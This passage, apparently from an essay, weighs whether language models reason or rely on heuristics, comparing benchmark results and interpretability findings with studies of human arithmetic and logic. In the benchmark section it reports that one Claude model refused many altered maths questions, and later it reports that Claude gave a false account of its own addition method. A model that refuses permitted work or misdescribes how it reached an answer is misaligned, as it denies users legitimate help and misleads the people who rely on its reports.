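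In the second test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with every use of "walk", "run" and "look". Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice", but the best network carried out only 1.2% of the new commands correctly. In the same test with "turn left", accuracy was 90.3%. The training data included the left-turn action in many other commands, such as "walk left", but the jumping action only with "jump" by itself.

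Lake and Baroni concede that this test may be unfair to a network, which has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. With eight of these, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should need only enough evidence to recognise "jump" as an action, so this gradual improvement looks more like a growing ensemble of heuristics.

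The errors on "turn left" are even stronger evidence against a general procedure. In the run examined, all 45 mistakes were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another instruction. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Random slips in a general procedure would affect the longer command at least as often.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN benchmark doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones in later work, but their errors were still unsystematic.

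### Practice with new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) then showed that a network could pass the "jump" test if it was trained in the right skill. In *meta-learning*, a network trains on a series of small tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one. Each of their 100,000 training tasks had its own invented grammar. Words changed meaning between tasks, so the network had to work out the current meanings from a few examples.

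They compared this network, a small standard transformer, with 25 people. Both had to translate made-up words into coloured circles:

```
dax             RED
lug             BLUE
dax fep         RED RED RED
dax kiki lug    BLUE RED
```

After 14 examples, people gave the right answer to 80.7% of new instructions and the network to 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%.

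The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the training answers deliberately included typical human mistakes at about the rate people make them, so the network learned to be wrong roughly that often. Always taking a network's most likely answer is a better measure of its ability, and when the researchers did this, the best of the trained networks made no mistakes.

They also trained transformers on SCAN. The table gives the percentage of commands that each kind of network got right:

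| Test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| New uses of "jump" | 1.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences | 20.8% | not reported | 0% |

The two transformers have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain why the ordinary one failed to use "jump" correctly. But the network that used new words correctly got none of the longer sequences right, so a network can evidently be systematic with new words without being systematic with longer sequences.

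### Larger problems

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested how language models perform as problems grow. They used multiplication, puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two that are next to each other. They represented each solution as a graph of steps to measure how many steps depend on one another.

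GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. On all three tasks, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems got larger. The team then gave the older GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems that had answers but no intermediate steps. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. Training it far beyond the point where its scores levelled off didn't help.

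Several details suggest that the models were matching patterns. When a model answered correctly, the partial calculations that the problem required had appeared more often in its training data. Models also got some digits right in otherwise wrong answers, especially the first and last. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two inputs, and the first depends mostly on their first digits. When GPT-3 had to write out its working for four-digit by two-digit problems, a size it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working, so it can't have reached those answers by correctly following the steps it wrote.

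Dziri and colleagues add a mathematical argument that errors accumulate. Suppose a solution repeats one step many times. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and c the greatest chance that a calculation already off track gets back onto it at any step. As the number of steps grows, the chance of being right sinks to at most

```
c / (c + ε)
```

If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, this limit is about 9%. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that c is much smaller than ε, since a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck.

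The argument is sound, but it applies equally to a pupil who knows long multiplication, makes occasional mistakes and never checks the work. If the pupil catches errors often enough for c to be 9%, the limit rises to 90%. So a gradual decline on longer problems is poor evidence of heuristics. GPT-3's sudden failure on problems just outside the sizes it was trained on is much better evidence.

### New names and numbers

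Researchers can also test for a general method by keeping a problem's structure and changing its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each question with new names and numbers, and gave them to 25 models, which wrote out their steps before answering.

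Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the difference for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Accuracy fell further when questions included more conditions, such as a second price change during a phone call and then a discount on the total.

The largest drops in accuracy came from adding an irrelevant remark to the question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-mini, fell by over 65% on questions of this kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models do no genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data.

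Part of their evidence is that a model's score varied across 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an 80% chance of getting any question right, whatever names and numbers the question used, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

The average drop is better evidence, but it too is less general than it seemed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a statistically significant change in accuracy in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the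 eight. With only 100 original questions, however, the test could easily miss a real but modest drop, so the other 12 models may not have been fully robust either.

The causes seemed to differ between models. The drop in Microsoft's phi-2 disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so its plan for solving the problem was probably sound. A small Gemma model recovered when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns. The researchers didn't retest the added conditions or the irrelevant remarks.

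Models that get the kiwi question wrong could also be misunderstanding what it means. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a reader might take the remark as a hint to leave out the small kiwis. But Mirzadeh's team also showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark, which made the required steps plain, and several of the stronger models hardly improved.

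### Models of 2025 and 2026

Every model that *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original questions. By 2026 the strongest models had largely closed this gap. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 questions in seven ways, each with increasing intensity. Changes to format and wording had little effect on the stronger models.

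Results on harder problems are similar. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, and both models now have newer versions. Open-weight models lost much more accuracy, and some, including Qwen3, fell to 0% on certain transformations.

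Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Refusals count as wrong answers, although they don't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

Even the stronger models did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to say that there is no answer. A system could follow every rule of arithmetic correctly and still fail these questions, because it also has to check whether the rules apply.

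The open models that did so badly on the altered AIME questions are reasoning models, so gaps remain even when models write out their working. When answering directly, even Gemini 3 Pro did much worse when it had to combine three facts instead of two. Length is also still a problem, at least for the addition models that Barman and colleagues tested in 2026.

### What failure and success can show

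A model can have a general method and still fail a test of it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many possible causes, including limited working memory. Models also confuse an old value with a newer one more often than people do, and the order or framing of information can change their answers. Tokenization can interfere too. For example, a model that reads 12345 as "123" and "45" has to work out which column each digit belongs in before it can add.

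Researchers can check for such causes by removing the obstacle and leaving the problem otherwise unchanged, as Długosz's team did with phi-2. If accuracy returns, the model already had at least part of the method. The test's format can also be the obstacle. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply when the same team asked for answers in an unfamiliar layout, and the model often returned nothing.

It may be unclear whether a base model's wrong answer is a failed attempt at a right one. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks contain wrong answers followed by an explanation of the mistake. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be accurately predicting such a passage. They compare testing a base model for correctness to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell the patient's sex.

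Success is just as hard to interpret. Column addition and the method described earlier, which combines a rounded estimate with the last digit, both get every two-digit sum right, so scores on two-digit sums can't distinguish them. Longer sums might, but a model with further rules for the extra digits would also pass that test. A large enough ensemble can match a general algorithm on any finite set of problems.

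New words make a stricter test than new combinations of old ones. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, connect this to Evans's language of 100 sentences. We can teach a speaker one sentence with a new name and see whether they understand the other sentences that contain it. Someone who has only a list of sentence meanings won't understand them. The "jump" test has the same design, so a model that passes it can't be relying on a plain list.

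The meta-learning network handled new words almost perfectly but failed on every longer sequence, so whatever it had learned was narrower than the grammar that generated the commands. That result still leaves many other methods possible. Behavioural tests can show where a method works and where it stops working, and the pattern of errors may make some methods more likely than others, but researchers have to look inside a model to find out which one it uses.

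### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication is a good example because researchers have both scores and a view of the mechanism. The middle digits of a product depend on nearly everything in the problem. For 36 × 59:

```
units       6×9 = 54                  write 4, carry 5
tens        3×9 + 6×5 + 5 = 62        write 2, carry 6
hundreds    3×5 + 6 = 21              write 21
```

36 × 59 is 2,124. The last digit depends only on 6 × 9, but the tens digit depends on three single-digit products. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products.

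Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly, units digit first. After ordinary training, a two-layer network got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the full answers. It learned the digits at either end but never mastered the four in the middle. We would expect this if the network had learned partial rules, since short rules exist only for the outer digits.

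A 12-layer network did no better. The paper concludes that scale doesn't help, which seems too strong because it also cites a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after training on multiplication.

Two changes to training repaired the small network. The first, *implicit chain-of-thought*, starts with training examples that include the written steps, then removes a few more tokens of those steps at each stage until only the question and answer remain. The resulting network answered 1,000 new problems directly and got all of them right. The second adds a training signal that makes the network predict the running sum in each column, such as the 62 above. This network reached 99% accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough for a highly accurate method, although ordinary training had not produced one.

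In the network trained by the first method, attention heads in the first layer each pick out a pair of digits and store information about their product at an earlier position in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the products needed for the current digit. The researchers could read the running sum from this network's activity much more accurately than from the failed network's. The successful network also represents digits by Fourier features, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another, a pattern the researchers did not see in the failed network.

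*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes failures at long multiplication to the layout of the problem. When the digits are in a single line, those that must be combined are far apart. In a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. If this is right, the failures are weak evidence about what neural networks in general can learn, though language models do read numbers in a line.

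The two repaired networks work slightly differently, which their scores of 100% and 99% don't reveal. Both collect products of pairs of digits, but the network that was trained on running sums also has an attention head that attends to all the required digits at once.

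## Do people reason with heuristics, and is there a double standard?

Schoolchildren who get the same sums right may also use different methods, and a single child often uses several. By the 1980s psychologists widely accepted that six- and seven-year-olds add small numbers only by counting up from the larger one. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If this account, called the *min* model, is right, children should take steadily longer as the smaller number increases, and studies in Europe and North America found that they do.

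Siegler (1988) argues in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that the model is nonetheless wrong. Siegler timed young children and asked them how they had got each answer. The times averaged over all the problems fitted the min model as before, but the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of the problems. They described five methods altogether, and most children used at least three. The times support their reports. The size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in times when children reported counting up from the larger number, but never as much as 40% when they reported another method.

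Earlier researchers averaged several methods and mistook the result for a single method. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they average a component's effect over many prompts, because a model may also handle different problems in different ways.

Siegler and colleagues built a computer simulation of how children choose between counting from one, counting up from the larger number, and remembering the answer when adding. It links each problem to several possible answers, some of them wrong. The link from 2 + 1 to 3 has 80% of the total strength of that problem's links, so when the program tries to remember the answer, it gets 3 four times out of five. It gives a remembered answer only if the link is stronger than a set threshold. Otherwise it chooses a method again, favouring those that have been fast and accurate on this problem and in general.

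The simulation reproduces some odd details of children's behaviour. Young children count up from the larger number more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they often count from one. Counting up saves nine of the ten counts on 9 + 1 but only five on 5 + 5, and young children find it harder to start counting in the middle. Each correct answer also strengthens the link between the problem and that answer, so counting gradually becomes unnecessary.

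Each of these methods gives a complete answer by itself, whereas in Llama many partial rules contribute to the same answer at once. A child's five methods are therefore more like a set of small algorithms, with a way of choosing between them, than like a bag of heuristics.

### Sums that adults remember

Adults also mix methods. In *Give or Take*, adults said they had remembered the answer to 63% of additions, counted for 24%, and changed the problem into an easier one for about 10%. The study cites LeFevre and colleagues' figure of 71% for remembered answers to one-digit problems. Adults take longer to add 9 + 6 than 3 + 4, mainly because they more often have to work out the larger sums.

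People choose a method partly by how familiar a problem looks. Metcalfe (2010) had people practise sums such as three + four and six + nine and then tested them on four + six. They more often reported remembering the answer to this new sum, although they had practised its numbers only in other sums. Metcalfe also concluded that people work sums out more often when they hear them than when they see them in digits. Llama's accuracy also varied when Naganna and colleagues put the same problem into symbols, words and code.

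Some psychologists doubt that adults recall small sums from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the possibility that adults count so fast that it feels like remembering. One test is whether practising one sum helps with another. Someone who works out B + 3 by going through C, D and E also practises B + 2, and people get faster at B + 2 as a result. If adults counted the same way with numbers, practising 4 + 3 should make them faster at 4 + 2.

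Chen tested this in three experiments with 108 people. They got faster at the sums they repeated but showed no sign of improving on related ones. By the standard Evans proposed for tacit rules, these sums look like separate entries in a lookup table. Thevenot and Barrouillet object that an earlier defence of the view that people remember the answers left out some of the problems that matter, and psychologists were still arguing about it in 2025.

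People also use partial rules that are more like the ones in language models. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* describes experiments in which people judge whether an equation is correct. They usually reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22. Any multiple of an even number is even, which rules out 23 but not 22. Like the neuron for results between 150 and 180, this check rules out some answers but doesn't identify the correct one.

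People may not be using a rule here. *The Odd-Even Effect in Addition* found a strong effect of this kind when both numbers were even, and considered two explanations. People might apply a rule about odd and even numbers, or they might just be more familiar with even answers. As with Llama's neurons, the same responses could fit more than one description.

Some of this processing is involuntary. In another experiment that the multiplication study describes, people saw two digits, such as 3 and 7, followed by a number such as 18, and had to say whether either digit appeared in it. The task required no arithmetic, but people answered more slowly when the number was close to the digits' product.

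### Children who follow the wrong rule

Written subtraction looks more like the execution of an algorithm, even when children get it wrong. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, describe a computer system that looked for patterns in the errors of 1,300 pupils on 20,000 test items. It explained a pupil's wrong answers by making small changes, which they called *bugs*, to the correct procedure.

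A bug has to explain a lot before researchers accept it. According to Brown and VanLehn, in *Repair Theory*, it must predict which problems a child will get wrong and also the digits of the wrong answers. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that researchers found 76 kinds in subtraction. Here are the correct answer to one problem and the answers that two bugs produce:

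```
borrow from the next column                365 − 109 = 256
borrow from the leftmost column            365 − 109 = 166
add ten to the 5 but take nothing away     365 − 109 = 266
```

VanLehn attributes the second line to the pupils' textbooks, which introduced borrowing only with two-column problems such as 65 – 19, where the next column is also the leftmost. Borrowing from the next column and borrowing from the leftmost column therefore both fit every example, just as plus and quus both fit every sum that Kripke's imaginary person has done. When a third column appears, the two rules give different results, and a pupil who hasn't settled on one gets stuck and improvises.

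This explains why bugs can change from one problem to the next. On one test, a pupil first borrowed without taking anything away, then borrowed correctly on two problems, and then took from the leftmost column on seven others. VanLehn thinks the pupil had the same incomplete procedure throughout and tried different ways around the gap.

These errors depend on steps of the written method, such as borrowing, whereas Llama's failures after ablation followed ranges and digit patterns in the numbers. This suggests that pupils execute something like the column algorithm. But VanLehn says that most pupils treat arithmetic procedures as arbitrary manipulations of symbols. If so, a child can execute an algorithm with little understanding of why it works. The clearest sign of reasoning may be what the child does when the algorithm no longer gives the next step.

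### When beliefs get in the way of logic

People also find simple logic surprisingly hard. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. They have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add 3 than 7. They do better when the rule is familiar. If the cards show people's drinks and ages, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly choose "beer" and "16". Education helps with the abstract version but doesn't make people reliable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites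 a study in which fewer than half of mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved the abstract version.

Beliefs also affect how people judge arguments. Lampinen and colleagues give these two examples:

```
All students read.                          All students read.
Some people who read also write essays.     Some people who read are professors.
So some students write essays.              So some students are professors.
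```

Both arguments are invalid, since the readers in the second line might all be non-students. Yet people often accept the first and are much less likely to accept the second. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured this *belief bias* in 1983. Their participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also sometimes rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

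Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of these kinds and gave them to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They recruited 625 people, then another 360 whom they offered a bonus for solving the card task. They also included simple questions about comparisons, such as what follows "if puddles are bigger than seas". People and models nearly always got these right, whether or not the answer was believable.

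On the syllogisms, both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. Most still took some account of the logic, though Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model relied more heavily on content. The same problems also tended to be hard for people and models, and the models were less confident on syllogisms that people took longer to answer.

In the card task everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People did no better than that overall, and the bonus made no significant difference. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. The models generally did better than people, and they too did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

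Lampinen and colleagues see two possible reasons for the resemblance. The models may have copied faulty arguments from text that people wrote, or they may have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which helps in predicting text just as it helps people in daily life. The second explanation would make the resemblance better evidence of a shared way of thinking, since someone can copy a mistake without making it for the same reason. Some of the mistakes also differ. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, such as D and 3, while models more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

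These models date from 2022 and 2023 and answered directly, so the results don't establish whether current models have the same bias. They do show that people, like models, are sensitive to content when they reason. General knowledge seemed to interfere with Kim and colleagues' circuit for syllogisms in GPT-2, and people's behaviour shows the same flaw, though possibly for different reasons.

### A heuristic with exact steps

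The psychologists who study mental shortcuts often describe them as procedures. *Take-the-best*, a well-known example from Gigerenzer's school, is a method for deciding which of two things has more of something. Suppose we want to know which of two towns has more inhabitants, and we have a few clues:

| Clue | How often it is right | Alford | Benton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a university | 90% | yes | yes |
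| Has a main-line station | 80% | yes | no |
| Has a theatre | 70% | no | yes |
| Has a hospital | 65% | no | yes |

The towns and percentages are invented. The percentage is the clue's *validity*, which is the share of correct choices it gives among pairs of towns that it tells apart. Take-the-best has three rules:

1. **Search:** look at the clues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. **Stopping:** stop at the first clue that one town has and the other lacks.
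3. **Decision:** choose the town that has it.

Both towns have a university, so we check the next clue, a station, which only Alford has. We then choose Alford without looking at the other two clues. If the towns match on every clue, we guess.

These rules fix every step for any pair of towns, so take-the-best is an algorithm, even though it can give the wrong answer about which town is larger. A person who uses this kind of heuristic is therefore also executing an algorithm.

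We can't transfer that conclusion directly to Llama. Take-the-best and Llama's rules are both called heuristics, but they combine evidence in nearly opposite ways. Take-the-best ignores the theatre and the hospital once the station has decided the answer. Llama's heuristics all add to the logits, so two weaker rules can outweigh a stronger one. If we weighted each clue by its validity and added the weights, Benton would beat Alford by 2.25 to 1.7. Whether Llama's method amounts to an algorithm depends on how we describe the whole ensemble.

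### The double-standard argument

Since people rely on shortcuts so much, it may seem unfair to deny that language models reason because they do so too. The argument runs:

1. People reason.
2. People rely on heuristics, at least some of the time when they are reasoning.
3. So relying on heuristics doesn't rule out reasoning.
4. So a model's reliance on heuristics doesn't show that it isn't reasoning.

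The qualification in the second premise matters because an adult who remembers that 3 + 4 is 7 isn't reasoning at that moment, even though they reason at other times. The argument depends on cases in which people reason with heuristics. Someone who uses take-the-best to choose between two towns is a plausible case, because they weigh something they know and draw a conclusion from it. Another is someone who rejects 6 × 4 = 23 because the answer must be even.

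The word "heuristic" also changes meaning between the third and fourth steps, because people's heuristics are mental shortcuts and a model's are units that respond to patterns. Defenders can repair the argument by dropping the word. Single brain cells don't carry out long division, so if people reason, they do it with parts that each do something much simpler. So finding simple parts inside a model can't show that the model isn't reasoning.

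Højer's case against reasoning in language models is a good test of the argument. Højer objects that nothing in a model's training enforces logical consistency, and proposes a way to measure how far a model falls short. Take a problem x and a change t that leaves its logic as it was, such as replacing "write essays" with "are professors". If P is the probability the model gives to each possible continuation, then the model is approximately consistent under such changes when

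```
distance( P(· | x), P(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε     for every such change t
```

where ε is small. Højer notes that researchers often deny that models reason because irrelevant changes affect their answers. But belief bias is the same failure in people. If this failure ruled out reasoning, then most participants in those experiments weren't reasoning about the syllogisms.

Højer could reply that people ought to ignore irrelevant changes, even though they often don't. This standard comes partly from Tversky and Kahneman's work on rational decisions. But Højer also says that a low ε would show only that a model is stable, so the objection is that models lack a guarantee, whatever their score. People seem to have no such guarantee either, so its absence can't be enough to show that models don't reason.

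### Comparing people and models fairly

Defenders of the argument suspect that critics compare models with an idealised human. Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation*, the habit of judging nonhumans against an exaggerated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar, where critics may expect a network to be almost perfect before crediting it with human-like competence, yet overlook mistakes when assessing people.

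The distinction between competence and performance is supposed to prevent a double standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Firestone's (2020) argument that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. For example, a model not trained to answer questions may fail a test because it can't reply in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

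Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers often apply the distinction in only one direction. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it really has the ability, but when it fails, they seldom ask whether something other than a lack of ability caused the failure.

One example concerns long sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. In an earlier study, people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

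Other cases are harder to settle. Language models did well on puzzles that require applying a change in one string of letters to another string, but did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to see analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible and point out that people can look back at the scrambled alphabet as they work.

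Replies of this kind can excuse almost any failure. Millière and Buckner warn that a claim about performance limits needs independent evidence, or people will use it to rescue a theory that the data contradict. They add that researchers rarely provide such evidence even for humans.

Models have an advantage here because researchers can look inside them. Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained on modular addition had formed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new problems. Its score on those problems improved later in training, once the memorised answers had gone. In that case, the researchers could show why the network was more competent than its score suggested.

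Millière and Rathkopf also criticize *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs from ours, however well the model performs. If a model learned a general algorithm for addition that people don't use, it would still be competent at addition. They accept human thought as a starting point for the search but don't treat its features as necessary conditions, even though it is the only undisputed example we have.

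This defence applies to fewer models than it seems to. Millière and Rathkopf say that a giant lookup table would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't deal with new cases. They care whether the method is robust and general. It would be chauvinism to dismiss Llama's method because it doesn't carry digits, but it would not be chauvinism to dismiss it because it fails on longer numbers. The double-standard argument likewise removes one reason for denying that a model reasons, but failure to generalise is still a reason to deny it.

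### What else people can do

The best reply to the argument accepts that people use heuristics but points out that they can also reason without them. The adult who remembers the answer to 3 + 4 can also add 3,486 and 7,957 on paper, notice a mistake, explain why a carry is needed, and extend the method to numbers of any length. On this view, these abilities make people reasoners, even if they also use shortcuts. So it matters which of these abilities language models lack.

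*Noticing errors.* Siegler's simulation has a simple built-in check, since it gives a remembered answer only if the link to it is strong enough. Models have some basis for a similar check. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, they tended to be more confident when they were right, and the same paper cites work in which models learned to verify and correct their own output. Some strong models of 2026 still failed to object to impossible premises, which takes a related skill. But people miss errors too. A pupil who writes 365 – 109 = 166 could add 166 and 109, get 275, and see the mistake, yet pupils with this bug repeat it on problem after problem.

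*Justifying steps.* Claude gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, and children sometimes do the same. In a later study, Siegler and Jenkins gave nine four- and five-year-olds addition problems over about 30 sessions, and seven of the children discovered that they could count up from the larger number. Some of them said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

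Adults can also state a rule without following it. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) found that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, even without time pressure, and that such errors occur among people who can fully explain what makes a number even. A sizeable minority thought that 400 is more even than 798. Still, Siegler's timings suggest that children's accounts of their methods are mostly right. To compare models with children, researchers would need to know how often a model's account matches the mechanism they trace, and they can't learn that from one false account by Claude.

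The evidence against models is strongest when a method has to be extended, at least for direct answers. Barman and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when additions were longer than those in training. Children can extend a method quickly once they have it. When Siegler and Jenkins introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one, children's use of the better method rose from 15% to 65% of the problems on which they counted. They kept using it when easier problems such as 7 + 4 returned. But children can also have trouble extending a method. Some who learned to borrow with two columns went wrong with three and needed another lesson, after which the same procedure would work for any number of columns.

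Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once on paper. Nobody would conclude that the student lacked the ability. It is therefore best to compare a model's direct answer with what a person can do mentally, and a model that writes out its steps with a person using paper. Current reasoning models routinely write out their steps, so they don't lack this ability in any obvious way, although what those steps contribute is a separate question.

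### A difference in kind or in degree?

Psychologists have often explained belief bias and the card task by supposing that people have two systems, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and explicit. If only the second system reasons, and models have only the first, then people and models differ in kind. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that two systems are needed to explain the results. After a few examples, Chinchilla went from strongly biased to nearly perfect on the simple comparisons, though the network was the same. They suggest that a model may learn to choose between the intuitive answer and the logical one, but they had no direct evidence of such a mechanism.

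The abilities in the reply also vary too much among people to mark a sharp boundary. Slower participants did better at the card task than faster ones, and mathematicians often failed it. If checking an answer and explaining it correctly were necessary for reasoning, many children and hurried adults would not be reasoning when they solve problems. One can answer that they have the competence to check and explain, and could do so under better conditions. A fair comparison has to allow the same answer for models when independent evidence supports it.

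None of these four abilities clearly marks a difference in kind, which would require an ability that every human reasoner has and no model has. But people and models still differ greatly in how well they extend a method. A pupil who learns which column to borrow from has corrected one step, and the correction carries over to every longer subtraction. An ensemble with separate rules for different ranges and digits may have no single step to correct.

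## Does writing out the steps turn heuristics into an algorithm?

Most of the mechanisms described so far produce an answer such as 158 or 95 in a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its working makes one pass for each token, and on each pass it can read the tokens it has already written. So it could use learned heuristics for each small step while the steps together follow the procedure taught in school.

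### One long addition

Suppose a model adds 58,367 and 26,485 in writing:

```
units            7 + 5     = 12     write 2, carry 1
tens             6 + 8 + 1 = 15     write 5, carry 1
hundreds         3 + 4 + 1 = 8      write 8, carry 0
thousands        8 + 6 + 0 = 14     write 4, carry 1
ten thousands    5 + 2 + 1 = 8      write 8
answer           84,852
```

In the tens line, the model has to find the 6 and the 8, read the carry from the line above, and produce 15. It could do this with the kind of heuristics that Llama uses for 226 – 68. One neuron might favour results between 12 and 17, and another results that end in 5. Only 200 problems can come up in a column, because each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two. If the heuristics get all 200 right and the attention heads always find the right digits, the model can add numbers of any length that fits in its context. To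 answer directly, it would have to handle 10 billion pairs of numbers below 100,000.

Marr's algorithmic level can therefore apply to the sequence of written lines as well as to the activity behind one token. An ensemble of heuristics picks out 15 in a single step, while the rule for carrying determines each line from the one before, which makes the whole sequence an algorithm. The two descriptions are compatible, just as a pupil who remembers that 6 + 8 is 14 is still adding in columns.

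The written lines don't prove that the model is following the procedure, though. It might have worked out 84,852 some other way and filled in a familiar layout. To find out, we can change the carry at the end of the tens line from 1 to 0 and let the model continue. If it follows the procedure, it will write 7 in the hundreds column and finish with 84,752. If it still writes 84,852 and doesn't mention the mistake, it probably wasn't using the written carry.

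Writing out the steps also removes small inaccuracies. The heuristics may give 15 only slightly more weight than 14 or 16, but once the model has written 15, the next pass starts from exactly 15. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, describe this as a form of error correction and an advantage of reasoning in tokens over reasoning in internal activity alone. The drawback is that a wrong digit also becomes definite once it is written.

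### How errors add up

If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. A 100-step calculation at 99% accuracy per step succeeds about 37% of the time, as does a 1,000-step calculation at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a calculation ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

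Checking has the same effect. If a model is right 99% of the time and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, it is effectively right 99.9% of the time. Voting can do much better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

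```
1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ )
```

The table shows the chance of completing a whole calculation when a single attempt at a step is right 99% of the time:

| Steps | No checking | Nine in ten errors repaired | Voting, lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 36% |

A lead of four votes raises the chance over a million steps to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

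All these figures assume that errors are independent, but they may not be if the model relies on an ensemble of heuristics. If its heuristics favour the wrong answer for 9 + 7 + 1, the model will tend to make the same mistake every time that column comes up, and voting will select the wrong answer.

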